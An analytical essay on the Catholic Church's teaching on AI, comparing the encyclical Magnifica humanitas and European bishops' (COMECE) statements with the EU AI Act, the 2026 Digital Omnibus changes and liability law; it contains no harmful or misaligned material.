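The most disputed passage of *Magnifica humanitas* is no. 99. Leo writes that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and have no inner knowledge of love, friendship, work or responsibility. He adds that they may simulate understanding without understanding what they produce. The economist Michael Strain calls this the encyclical's most provocative section and applauds Leo for denying that the models have a moral conscience. The National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* also defends the claim, but concedes that the encyclical offers no arguments for it, which has led some readers to treat it as a prejudice or a dogma.

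The tradition behind the passage does offer arguments. Dmitrijs Kravcenko, in *§99 of Magnifica Humanitas and the Failure of Moral Imagination*, traces it to three sources. These are the view of Aristotle and Aquinas that the soul is the form of a living body, the thing that makes matter into an organism; the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that we perceive and understand the world through our bodies; and Hubert Dreyfus, an American critic of early AI. On this view, as Kravcenko puts it, a conscious mind is not "a free-floating computation". This is a serious philosophical position that an atheist can hold, but it is contested. Dreyfus also aimed his criticism at programs that followed explicit rules, so it does not automatically apply to systems that learn from data.

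Chris Olah, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the press conference launching the encyclical, and many people took his remarks as a rejoinder to the pope, according to Commonweal. Olah said that researchers keep finding "mysterious, even unsettling" things inside AI models. The University of Vienna blog quotes him as saying that these include evidence of introspection and of internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease".

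The word "functionally" leaves room for Leo to be right. A state inside a model could affect its behaviour much as fear affects ours without the model feeling anything. But the Vatican's complaint that the Turing test ignores how a machine generates its responses does not refute Olah's evidence, which concerns the inside of the models. The Vatican would have to say what evidence, if any, could count against its view. In no. 32 of *Antiqua et nova* it writes only that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which sounds like a claim that research could overturn, but in no. 61 it writes that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy, which sounds more like a claim about what a machine is.

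Some philosophers and technologists go further than Olah. Santa Clara University's *Do You Think You Understand AI Consciousness* describes a webinar at which a speaker summarised arguments that AI models might be conscious, or that people should treat them as if they were. The argument for treating them as conscious is about caution, so a firm belief that machines feel nothing doesn't answer it unless the believer can also show that the risk of being wrong is negligible.

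Most of the bishops' case would hold even if Leo were wrong about machines. If human worth does not depend on abilities, finding that a machine shared some of those abilities would not change that worth. Biased hiring software would still cause harm, and concentrated power would still be dangerous. It would also still make sense for the law to hold humans responsible for automated decisions, because a company should not escape liability by blaming its product.

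But the same reasoning creates a difficulty for the church. If worth does not depend on abilities, a machine's lack of them does not by itself show that it has no worth. A Catholic can reply that dignity comes from being human, a living creature made in God's image, and that this includes an unconscious patient but not a computer. The reply is consistent, but it relies on the theology that secular allies had set aside. Without that theology, the fifth principle's appeal to human uniqueness depends on a debate about consciousness. The bishops' closing demand that AI remain "a means" depends on the same debate, since a being that could suffer would have some claim to be treated as more than a means.

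## How the statement compares with earlier bishops' texts on AI

A legal proposal first led COMECE to consider whether a machine can be more than a means. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots. In paragraph 59(f), Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. COMECE's secretariat objected the same year in replies to two consultations, one on defective products and one on robotics. COMECE warned that a robot with legal personality might in time claim a full range of rights.

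The fuller argument came two years later, in COMECE's *Robotisation of Life* (2019). According to COMECE, a working group of theologians, philosophers, lawyers and engineers under Antonio Autiero wrote it while an EU expert group was drafting ethics guidelines for AI. The group reported that Parliament had recommended electronic personality, but Parliament had only asked the European Commission to study the idea, as a long-term option alongside others such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

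### Why COMECE opposed legal personality for robots

The working group began with whom the law already treats as a person. Human beings have legal personality because they are human. Companies have it as a legal fiction, but people always act on their behalf. If a haulage firm's lorry crushes a parked car, the car's owner can sue the firm, whose directors decided how to maintain the lorry.

The group then argued that responsibility requires freedom, and that "freedom is more than autonomy". A robot that steers itself around a warehouse has autonomy, but a worker there can also ask whether her rules are good and refuse to follow them. The group held that robots cannot do this, at least at their present stage of development, so they cannot answer for harm and "the ultimate responsibility always lies on humans". It also held that existing law on defective products, and on damage by things in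 a person's care, already offered workable solutions.

Some of the supporting points are weak. The group claimed that a legal status for robots would conflict with Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law. But registering a robot does not take that recognition away from anyone. The group also rejected a proposal to borrow the liability rules for animals because it feared that lawyers would start to treat robots as living things. But under those rules a farmer pays for the damage his bull does, so a human is still responsible, as the group wanted.

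The comparison with companies is more awkward, because a company has no freedom of its own either. A supporter of electronic persons could say that people would back a robot too. Its maker and owner would pay into a fund in its name, and a cyclist it knocked down would claim from that fund. The best answer is the practical objection that a manufacturer could put €5,000 into the fund and owe nothing more when the robot caused €500,000 of damage. The legal fiction would then shield the people who chose to sell the machine.

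Lawyers raised doubts unrelated to theology. RENFORCE Blog (2018), a law blog at Utrecht University, questioned what Parliament meant by a robot that takes decisions, since under a loose definition even the Game of Life, a simulation with a few simple rules, would qualify. It also reported that Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning had suggested at a seminar in Utrecht that it was still possible to trace the human involvement in a robot's actions.

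The working group assumed that a machine acts only according to its original programming. This was already doubtful in 2019 for systems that learn from data, and it looks weaker now. The group's conclusion about human responsibility doesn't depend on this premise, since people still decide to train a model, sell it and use it to rank job applicants. But fault becomes harder to prove. A rejected applicant may be sure that someone is responsible for the software and still have no way to show what went wrong inside it.

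### What became of the proposal

The European Commission never proposed electronic personality. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need it, and Parliament itself took that view in an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI. The AI Act places its duties on the people and organisations that supply or use AI systems. COMECE's position therefore prevailed, but there is no sign that the bishops' objection was decisive. Many others also opposed the idea, including more than 150 experts who signed an open letter against it in 2018.

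COMECE has had less success with the other half of its argument, that injured people must be able to hold a person to account. In *A European Call for Responsibility* (2024), COMECE's ethics commission welcomed the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have given claimants better access to evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised law on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap by treating software as a product. It should help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program, but it does little for the job applicant, whose loss is not an injury, property damage or destroyed data.

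### From the White Paper to the AI Act

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document issued before a law is proposed, and asked the public how the EU should regulate AI. The paper suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses and left out military AI. In its reply, COMECE asked for a "human-centric approach", according to The Tablet. It wanted European rules grounded in human dignity and the protection of privacy, covering subjects including child safety, data protection, cyber-security and money-laundering. It also wanted the EU, rather than individual governments, to coordinate the goals of AI, with human beings responsible for setting and overseeing them.

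Much of what The Tablet quotes from the reply on AI's benefits and risks, from more efficient farming to opaque decision-making, follows the White Paper almost word for word. COMECE largely accepted the European Commission's description of the problem. It added a shorter version of the 2019 argument, claiming that people are "qualitatively different from other beings" and capable of moral acts, and that nobody can therefore judge an AI system's actions by the moral criteria that apply to people.

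The 2024 text responded to the political agreement on the AI Act. Bishop Jamnik, as president of the ethics commission, signed a version dated 27 January, and COMECE released the text on 2 February. The commission welcomed the Act as "a genuine attempt" to shape the digital world responsibly, and offered eleven points for applying it and for further legislation. Several, such as risk assessment, risk management and technical documentation, are close to the Act's own terms. Others come from the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a charter that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life published in 2020 and invited Microsoft and IBM to sign.

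The commission again quoted the 2019 passage against legal personality in a discussion of intellectual property, where it asked whether copyright should protect a purely artificial system. If only a being capable of freedom can bear responsibility, it seems odd to let a machine hold the copyright to a song when nobody could sue the machine for infringing someone else's.

In its early 2024 press release, COMECE aligned itself with Pope Francis's call for a binding international treaty on AI, but the version dated 27 January contains no such call. COMECE may have added it in the final week, or the press office may have taken it from the pope's messages. In the January version, COMECE does ask for a discussion of an international moratorium on some research, to stop the development of machines with self-consciousness, but the press release omits this request.

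The moratorium is hard to reconcile with what the church has taught since. The ethics commission wrote in January 2024 that recent progress had made machine self-consciousness "a tangible possibility" rather than a speculative notion. If Leo XIV is right that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain, a moratorium would have nothing to prevent. The commission at least took seriously the possibility that researchers might build something to which we would have moral obligations.

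### Agius at the European Parliament

Emmanuel Agius, the ethics commission's moderator, spoke at a seminar at the European Parliament on 9 June 2026, two weeks after the Vatican published *Magnifica humanitas*. The seminar, held under Article 17, covered health and well-being in the age of AI, with a focus on isolation. Antonella Sberna, the Parliament vice-president responsible for the dialogue with churches, hosted it. Officials from the Cypriot presidency of the Council and from the European Commission took part, according to COMECE's *Artificial Intelligence must serve the human person* (2026).

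Agius's panel was called "Digital Fairness by Design", which recalls the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission was then preparing against manipulative design and similar practices. He was not replying to a particular bill, though. He said that technical regulation is not enough and that digital environments should strengthen authentic human relationships, not replace them. Whether they do so can depend on their design. For example, a chatbot for a lonely pensioner could be built to suggest that she ring her sister or to keep her chatting for another hour.

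COMECE's list of principles does not mention relationships, but Agius's speech somewhat supports reading "displace" in the fifth principle as a warning about machines replacing friends and carers. His commission had also published a paper on mental health in May, so it had considered the subject recently.

### What changed by October 2026

The table compares the four written texts. The 2020 column is based on The Tablet's report and the October 2026 column on COMECE's release, so "not mentioned" in those two is weaker evidence that the text omits a topic than it is in the other columns.

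| Subject | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Opposed at length | Not mentioned | Opposed, quoting 2019 | Not mentioned |
| Data protection | Not mentioned | Requested, with privacy | Privacy listed as a requirement | No reducing of people to data; privacy not named |
| Binding treaty | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Supported in the press release | International cooperation, but no treaty named |
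| Defence | A passing reference to dangerous military work | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI must serve peace; weapons not named |
| Discrimination | Concern about inequality and weaker groups | Named as a risk | AI should "never" be a source of it | Forbidden, with exclusion and manipulation |
| European capacity | Not mentioned | Goals coordinated at EU level | Not mentioned | Europe should strengthen it |
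| Shared digital goods | Fair access to resources in general | Not mentioned | "Sharing of information" only | A principle of its own |

The main theme the 2026 statement shares with the earlier texts is human responsibility. In 2019, the working group described a paradox in which people gain power over their surroundings through machines but lose agency to them. For example, a pilot who relies on the autopilot can fly in worse weather but makes fewer decisions during the flight. The 2026 statement's first principle, that human agency must remain paramount, seems to respond to this paradox, but it includes no guidance on how much control to give machines.

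Much of the October list comes from 2024, although the list is linked to the new encyclical. The ethics commission had already asked the EU that year to safeguard human dignity, the common good, subsidiarity, solidarity and justice, and had called the protection of democracy and the rule of law "of utmost importance". It had also demanded transparency, accountability and an end to discrimination. The bishops rearranged this material and added care for creation to the standards for innovation.

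The bishops' October call for Europe to build up its own digital capacities and help make AI is new. In earlier texts, COMECE mostly asked the EU to set limits on a technology that others were making. The principle on the digital commons and the demand that AI contribute to peace are also new.

In 2024 the ethics commission called risk assessment and technical documentation "necessary in accordance with the precautionary principle", the rule that authorities should act against a serious danger before they have full proof of it. COMECE's October 2026 release mentions none of these. The AI Act now requires both risk assessment and documentation for high-risk systems, which may explain the omission. But the EU postponed these duties, among others, through the Digital Omnibus, so the bishops had more reason to insist on them in October 2026 than in 2024.

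The omission of legal personality is easier to understand, since no EU institution was still proposing it. But the liability directive that COMECE had welcomed was withdrawn, so the third principle's demand for accountability has less legal backing than the ethics commission expected in 2024.

COMECE's secretariat wrote the first objection in 2017, a working group wrote the 2019 paper, and the ethics commission wrote the 2024 call. The October statement was adopted by the Assembly, which consists of delegates from all the EU's bishops' conferences, and this gives it more weight than a paper by advisers. It may also have made the statement more general, since bishops unfamiliar with liability law can vote for accountability more easily than for a rule on the burden of proof.

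### The US bishops' ten steps

The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) published *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity* on 3 September 2026, six weeks before the Brussels assembly, according to Catholic Culture's *USCCB publishes brief text on AI*. The one-page text consists of ten headings and two quotations, one of them from *Magnifica humanitas*.

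Both lists include human dignity, human responsibility for decisions, transparency and accountability, care for creation and the common good. Only the US bishops' headings include children and the vulnerable, the dignity of work, truth, and privacy and personal data, while only COMECE's include subsidiarity, discrimination, democracy, the digital commons and peace.

Some of this probably reflects differences between EU and US law. The EU has had a general data protection law since 2018, and COMECE had asked for it to be applied rigorously to robots and AI in a reply to an earlier consultation on digital ethics. The United States had no general federal privacy law when the US bishops took up AI with Congress in 2025, so they still had reason to ask for privacy protections.

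However, headings are a poor guide to the bishops' views. The ten steps do not mention war, but the June 2025 letter to Congress that they quote covers warfare, health care, education and civic life, according to USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*. The steps do not mention bias either, but the conference's communications committee supports legislation that would address it, according to USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence*. Similarly, the eight headings in COMECE's two-page statement do not mention children, work or privacy, but the full text may.

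COMECE remains interested in work and children. On 9 November 2026, three weeks after releasing the statement, COMECE (2026) published a separate paper on the future of work that examines AI as one of the forces changing employment. According to COMECE, it had also joined the bishops of the G7 countries in appealing to those countries' leaders for "ethical, transparent and democratic governance" of digital technology and AI. USCCB's *Building bridges peace justice and human dignity*, apparently the text of that appeal, has a section on protecting children and young people in the digital age.

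The choice of headings still matters, because many officials will see only the list. An official checking a proposal on companion chatbots for teenagers would have to look for children under "manipulation" or "human dignity" in the statement's list, but would find them in the second line of the US list.

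## The Commission's answer and the objection of digital rights groups

The European Commission had responded to the pope's appeal on AI months before the bishops made theirs. On 26 May 2026, the day after the Vatican published *Magnifica humanitas*, the Commission's technology spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that the Commission "could not agree more" with the pope. "What the Pope describes is what Europe is already doing," he said, according to Schaefer's *Pope Leo preaches to the Brussels choir* (2026). He said the same to EWTN News in June after a closed seminar on AI with church representatives. This was apparently the Article 17 seminar on the ethical and social impact of AI in which the Conference of European Churches, or CEC (2026), also took part.

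If Regnier is right, the bishops asked in October for something the EU was already providing. Digital rights groups disagree with him. In the same weeks, EU legislators were finishing the Digital Omnibus, which postponed some duties under the AI Act and loosened others.

### What the Commission says EU law already does

Camara (2026), in *EU tells EWTN News that Pope Leo’s AI vision mirrors Europe’s own*, reports that Regnier named four laws: the AI Act; the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to act against illegal content; the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their power; and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He also pointed out that the EU had banned social scoring and AI systems that exploit vulnerable people, and that it was protecting minors online.

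Much of this is true. The AI Act's first bans and its duties for makers of new general-purpose models already applied. If a machine alone refuses someone a loan, the GDPR usually lets that person ask for a human to review the decision. Europeans in 2026 therefore had legal protection against some of the harms that worry the pope, whatever happened to the rest of the AI Act.

Two of Regnier's claims overstated the law. According to *The EU responds to the Pope's call on AI* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026), he said at the May briefing that the EU's legal framework made it possible to protect women and minors from "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. Authorities already had some means to act under other laws, but the AI Act's ban on such systems was then only a provisional agreement.

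A journalist also asked Regnier whether the Commission would put Palantir, an American data analysis company, on its list of high-risk companies. He declined to discuss individual companies but said that there was "no legal loophole" and that the EU would completely ban any high-risk model that failed to meet the stricter criteria. The Act has no list of high-risk companies, because it classifies systems by their use. The stricter criteria were not yet in force, and the Act exempts many systems placed on the market before the criteria apply.

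### Why the Commission wanted to change the Act

The Commission's best argument for a delay is that the technical standards were late. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. A company that sells hiring software, for example, has to make it appropriately accurate and check its data for bias, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or how many errors are too many. European standards bodies are supposed to work out these details, and a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, a firm of thirty people would have had to guess, or pay consultants to guess, what an inspector would accept.

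In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that contains the AI part of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council blame the delay on missing standards, missing guidance and national governments that were slow to set up authorities. They argue that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly. A supporter of the delay could add that duties protect nobody if compliance can't be checked, and that a botched start might have discredited the whole Act.

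Two further reasons concern cost. Medical devices, for example, already fall under EU safety law, so their manufacturers might have to prove similar things under two sets of rules. Companies that outgrow the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise immediately face the rules for large companies, although they may employ hardly any more lawyers than before.

Some supporters of the delay were reluctant. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said his preference "would have been no extension" (Camara, 2026, *Brussels bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps days before Pope Leo’s AI encyclical*). The EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups also recommended tying the deadlines to the availability of standards, according to the EESC's *Digital Omnibus*.

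One weakness in the argument from missing standards is that the Act can apply without them, since they are only one way to comply. The Commission itself was responsible for some of the missing guidance, and governments for the missing authorities. It would have been unfair to make companies bear the consequences of these failures, but the delay shifts them to job applicants and benefit claimants, who must wait longer for the Act's protections.

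### How the Omnibus became law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. One part amended the AI Act, and the other concerned data protection, privacy, cybersecurity and data sharing. Parliament and the Council separated the AI part and hurried it through so that the new dates would take effect before 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to start (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

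The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees approved a joint report five days later, according to Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). The full Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed about how the Act should treat products that already fall under EU safety law, according to Mondaq (2026). They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May.

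Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. Both signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties apply some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates give companies and the public more certainty, but the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the legislators postpone them a second time.

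| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in fields such as hiring, welfare and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
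| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The other transparency duties started on 2 August 2026 as planned. The data part of the Omnibus was still under negotiation in August.

### What the Omnibus narrowed and what it added

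Besides changing the dates, the European Parliament and Council made several permanent changes to the Act. The delay in finishing the standards is a weaker justification for these changes, because they will remain after the standards are ready.

One change weakens the duty on organisations to see that their staff understand AI. They now only have to take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, and the law states that they need not guarantee any specific level. A welfare office that offers its caseworkers an online course probably complies, even if few of them could later explain why the software might be wrong.

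The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the main grounds for classifying AI in a product as high-risk. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape the duties for high-risk AI by calling a braking system a comfort feature.

AI in machinery leaves the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write comparable requirements into the EU's machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products under EU safety law, the Commission may lift individual AI Act duties where the product's own safety rules protect people at least as well.

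Companies slightly larger than the EU's small and medium-sized enterprises gain reliefs that smaller firms already had, including a simplified form for technical documentation and lower maximum fines. More organisations may also process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, but only if other data would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

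Not every change weakens the Act. The new ban covers systems built to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that can easily produce them because the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A general image generator therefore falls under the ban if any user can make a nude image of a classmate with a simple request and the company does nothing to prevent it. The legislators also gave the Commission's AI Office more power over AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, and over many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Office can inspect these providers' premises and impose fines.

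### The rights groups' case

Digital rights groups opposed the changes before the Commission proposed them. Amnesty International's open letter *Safeguard the AI Act* refers to an earlier joint letter, from July 2025, against delaying or reopening the Act. The fullest statement of the groups' case is *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of groups that campaign on privacy and other rights online. Nine organisations, including Amnesty International, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, wrote the paper jointly.

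EDRi mainly objects that the EU weakened safeguards before anyone had tried them. Employers had not yet been required to apply the high-risk duties to hiring software, so the evidence that these duties were too heavy came largely from companies preparing for them. EDRi adds that the Commission relied on talks with industry, did not carry out a robust impact assessment and made little use of the advisory forum that the Act provides for. It argues that if companies can reopen a law whenever its start date approaches, they can use the time before it applies to win what they lost in the original negotiations.

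Later events give this fear some support. On 4 November 2026 the news site Eunews reported that the Commission planned further simplification packages for 2027, including one on digital policy. That package might not change the AI Act, but companies have a reason to ask for more simplification.

The Commission denies that it has weakened anything important. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied to critics that "simplification does not mean softening our safeguards", according to European Newsroom. Regnier told EWTN that the Act was designed to adapt because AI was developing so fast. McNamara said after the June vote that the protections, including the requirement for human control, "all remain in place", Camara reported.

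McNamara is right that the main high-risk requirements are still in the law, but they will not apply until December 2027, so a woman rejected by hiring software early that year cannot rely on them. The delay may also affect people rejected long afterwards, because a high-risk system put on the market before the requirements apply stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. EDRi warns that this gives companies a reason to launch products before the deadline. The original Act contained the same exemption, but the Omnibus gives companies sixteen more months to qualify for it. Many AI products change often, which may limit the effect, although a company could argue that each update was minor.

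EDRi also holds that the delay does not give companies the certainty they were promised, because they still have to prepare for the same duties. It would have preferred prompt guidance and better-funded authorities. This was a good proposal in 2025, when there was time to act on it. By May 2026, with the deadline three months away and the standards unfinished, it would have done little to help a small company. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) also opposed the delay, but asked that any postponement at least be unconditional and non-renewable. The fixed dates make the postponement unconditional, but no law can stop a future Parliament and Council from changing them.

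The groups have a stronger case on the public register. Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify for the Act's exception for low-risk systems in sensitive fields, such as software that only sorts benefit claims by date. The original Act required a company to record this decision in an EU database that anyone could read. The Commission wanted to abolish that requirement. In February 2026, a coalition of 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals objected in EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) that doing so would weaken enforcement and save companies very little.

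Parliament and the Council kept the register but cut what companies must enter in it. A company still has to state which of the Act's exceptions it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. A journalist in Lisbon could find the benefits software in the register but not learn from the entry whether it is sold in Portugal. The legislators defend the shorter entry as more proportionate, and point out that authorities can still request the company's full assessment. But the company has to write that assessment anyway, so publishing a short summary would have added almost no work.

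On machinery, EDRi argues that product safety law is poorly suited to harms such as bias, surveillance and workers' loss of control over their pace of work. It blames pressure from industry and the German government for the change. Schaefer's description of the result as carving industrial applications out of the law completely is too strong, because the Commission has to write comparable requirements into the machinery rules. But those requirements concern the machine and its manufacturer. The legislators did not tell the Commission to carry over the duties of employers who use high-risk AI, such as informing workers about it. Software that employers buy specifically to monitor or rate their staff is still high-risk under the Act's section on employment.

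EDRi objects to the relief for mid-sized companies because a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its AI systems are. The category covers firms with up to about 750 employees, and a company of that size can sell surveillance tools to the police. The Omnibus requires these firms to maintain the same level of protection as larger ones, so the relief mainly affects paperwork and fines. But documentation is often the only way an inspector can find out how a system works.

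The groups are least convincing on the new ban. EDRi accepts that the harms are severe but argues that legislators rushed the ban and should have used the Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. It also says the wording focuses on identifiable people and body parts instead of consent. In the adopted text, however, the ban applies only where the person shown has not explicitly consented. EDRi's concern that companies may remove lawful material, such as information on sexual health, seems more reasonable. Whether they do will depend on how authorities apply the ban. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that a "headline ban" should not distract from the delays in the same deal.

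EDRi also acknowledges that public bodies and some companies will still have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it, although they may now reuse parts of their data protection assessments. Most products under EU safety law also stay within the AI Act.

Regnier's claim that Europe is already doing what the pope describes is therefore accurate for the bans, data protection and the duty to disclose chatbots, but not yet for the high-risk duties. Those duties were the EU's main answer to who is accountable when software helps to decide about a person's job or benefits. In the opinion article *Leone XIV and Ursula, a Shared “Magnifica” Problem*, Zangrandi (2026) notes that Leo asks for the courage to slow the adoption of AI when ethical maturity lags behind, whereas the Omnibus delays the rules while companies and public offices can go on adopting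 AI.

### Where COMECE stands on the Omnibus

COMECE does not appear to have published a position on the Omnibus as a whole or on the postponement of the high-risk duties. Its known comments concern the ban on nudifier apps. Friederike Ladenburger, its adviser on ethics, research and health, told EWTN in May that the ban was "legally justified" and that such apps objectify the person, according to Camara. Alessandro Calcagno, its assistant general secretary, recalled that COMECE's 2020 reply to the White Paper on AI had described children as the most vulnerable group. Their reported remarks do not mention the postponement, which was part of the same agreement as the ban.

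COMECE had been more outspoken about an earlier simplification package, the Commission's plan to loosen the rules under which large companies must prevent and report human rights abuses and environmental damage. In March 2025, COMECE (2025) accepted that businesses needed simpler rules but warned against "undermining the integrity" of the laws. Its general secretary, Manuel Barrios Prieto, said that competitiveness must not come at the expense of transparency and accountability.

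If COMECE applied the same test to AI, it could probably accept a shorter documentation form for mid-sized companies but would have good reason to object to the cuts to the public register. The delay is harder to judge by that test. COMECE might have agreed with McNamara that late rules are better than unworkable ones, or with EDRi that people should not have to wait for protection because institutions missed their own deadlines.

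The bishops could have settled this in October, but COMECE's release on their statement does not mention the Omnibus. The omission may be deliberate, since a statement of principles can outlast any one amendment, or it may simply reflect COMECE's small staff.

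## What the eight principles ask beyond existing EU law

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that Europe was already doing what the pope describes. COMECE's own ethics commission had come close to that view in February 2024, when Bishop Jamnik said in a COMECE press release that the AI Act was the first robust EU framework for AI and "does justice to the ethical foundations of the European Union". If he was right, most of the October principles should already have a counterpart in law.

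A law can mention a value in its preamble without obliging anyone to act on it, so a fair test of Regnier's claim must be based on legal duties. A principle is covered if binding rules impose duties on identifiable companies or authorities in most of the situations it concerns. It is partly covered if the rules apply to only some of those situations or are not yet in effect, and not covered if action is voluntary. This test does not suit the eighth principle, on peace, because the AI Act exempts military uses.

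### Human dignity and agency

The bishops want the EU to give human dignity priority in its legislation, according to *EU-Bischofskommission*. Dignity already comes first in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose Article 1 declares it inviolable. The Charter binds the EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. It rarely binds companies directly, so a job applicant or a patient depends on more detailed laws for protection.

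Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is the most relevant of these. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are starting to trust it too readily, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the employer or public office that uses the system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

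Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A company cannot easily avoid this rule by leaving the final decision to another company. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it.

Existing EU law partly covers the first principle, but neither rule specifies how much control is enough. The AI Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a decision, so an official could approve three hundred automated decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, spending ninety seconds on each. An inspector could argue that ninety seconds falls short of the support the Act requires, but only once the high-risk duties start in December 2027. Outside the high-risk fields, the Act requires no human oversight.

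### Standards for innovation and care for creation

The Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed in December 2022, resembles the bishops' second principle. It puts people at the centre of the digital transition and has chapters on solidarity and sustainability. Regnier could cite it as proof that the EU shares the bishops' values. But the declaration is political, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it.

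Binding law applies the principle's standards only in some cases. The treaty rule on subsidiarity limits what EU legislators may do but does not restrict what companies invent. Applicants to the EU's main research programme must assess the ethics of their projects, so the common good has some influence on publicly funded work. A company that funds its own research has no similar obligation until it has something to sell.

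Care for creation is the easiest standard to quantify. In no. 96 of *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican objects that AI models and their hardware consume vast amounts of energy and water, and that words such as "the cloud" hide this. The AI Act names environmental protection among its aims but contains few measures to achieve it. Providers of general-purpose models must record each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must show this record to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but need not publish it or give it to customers. A hospital comparing the energy use of two models therefore has no right to the figures. The Act also calls for standards bodies to work on energy use and encourages voluntary codes of conduct, but it sets no limit on consumption and does not require model providers to record water use.

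Providers of open models do not even have to record the energy figure, unless their model poses systemic risk. The legislators wanted to spare developers who give their models away this work. The exemption helps the digital commons of the sixth principle but works slightly against the second principle.

The EU's energy law goes further. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year, along with their share of renewable power and the waste heat they reuse. The threshold includes fairly small sites, since a 500-kilowatt centre running at full load would use about 4.4 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 1,250 households that each use 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Larger centres must also use their waste heat where feasible. But the directive covers only data centres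 in the EU, so if a company trains a model in Texas and sells it in Europe, the Texan centre does not have to report.

These are mostly duties to measure. Under the bishops' principle, care for creation should "guide" innovation, which suggests that someone should weigh what a system is for against what it consumes. EU law treats a data centre that forecasts floods the same as one that generates advertising videos. A good argument for leaving it that way is that officials would otherwise have to decide which computing deserves electricity. The EU's emissions trading system avoids that decision by making power stations pay for their carbon, which raises the price of electricity whatever it is used for.

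A carbon price does not protect a local aquifer, however. EU water law requires governments to control withdrawals from rivers and groundwater, so the permit process gives a district some protection against a new data centre's water use. That protection depends on how strictly the national authority applies the law, and it comes after a company has chosen its technology and site. EU law partly covers care for creation, mainly through reporting, but it has no binding rule that matches the wider demand for all five standards to guide innovation.

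### Responsibility, transparency and accountability

Regnier has a stronger case here. The AI Act even specifies who is responsible when several companies handle the same system, which the principle leaves open. Under Article 25, a firm takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns another system to a high-risk purpose. For example, a recruitment agency that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants cannot refer complaints to the chatbot's maker.

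People also have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because this right covers only high-risk systems, in effect it will not apply until the postponed duties do. Until then, people must rely on the GDPR, which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

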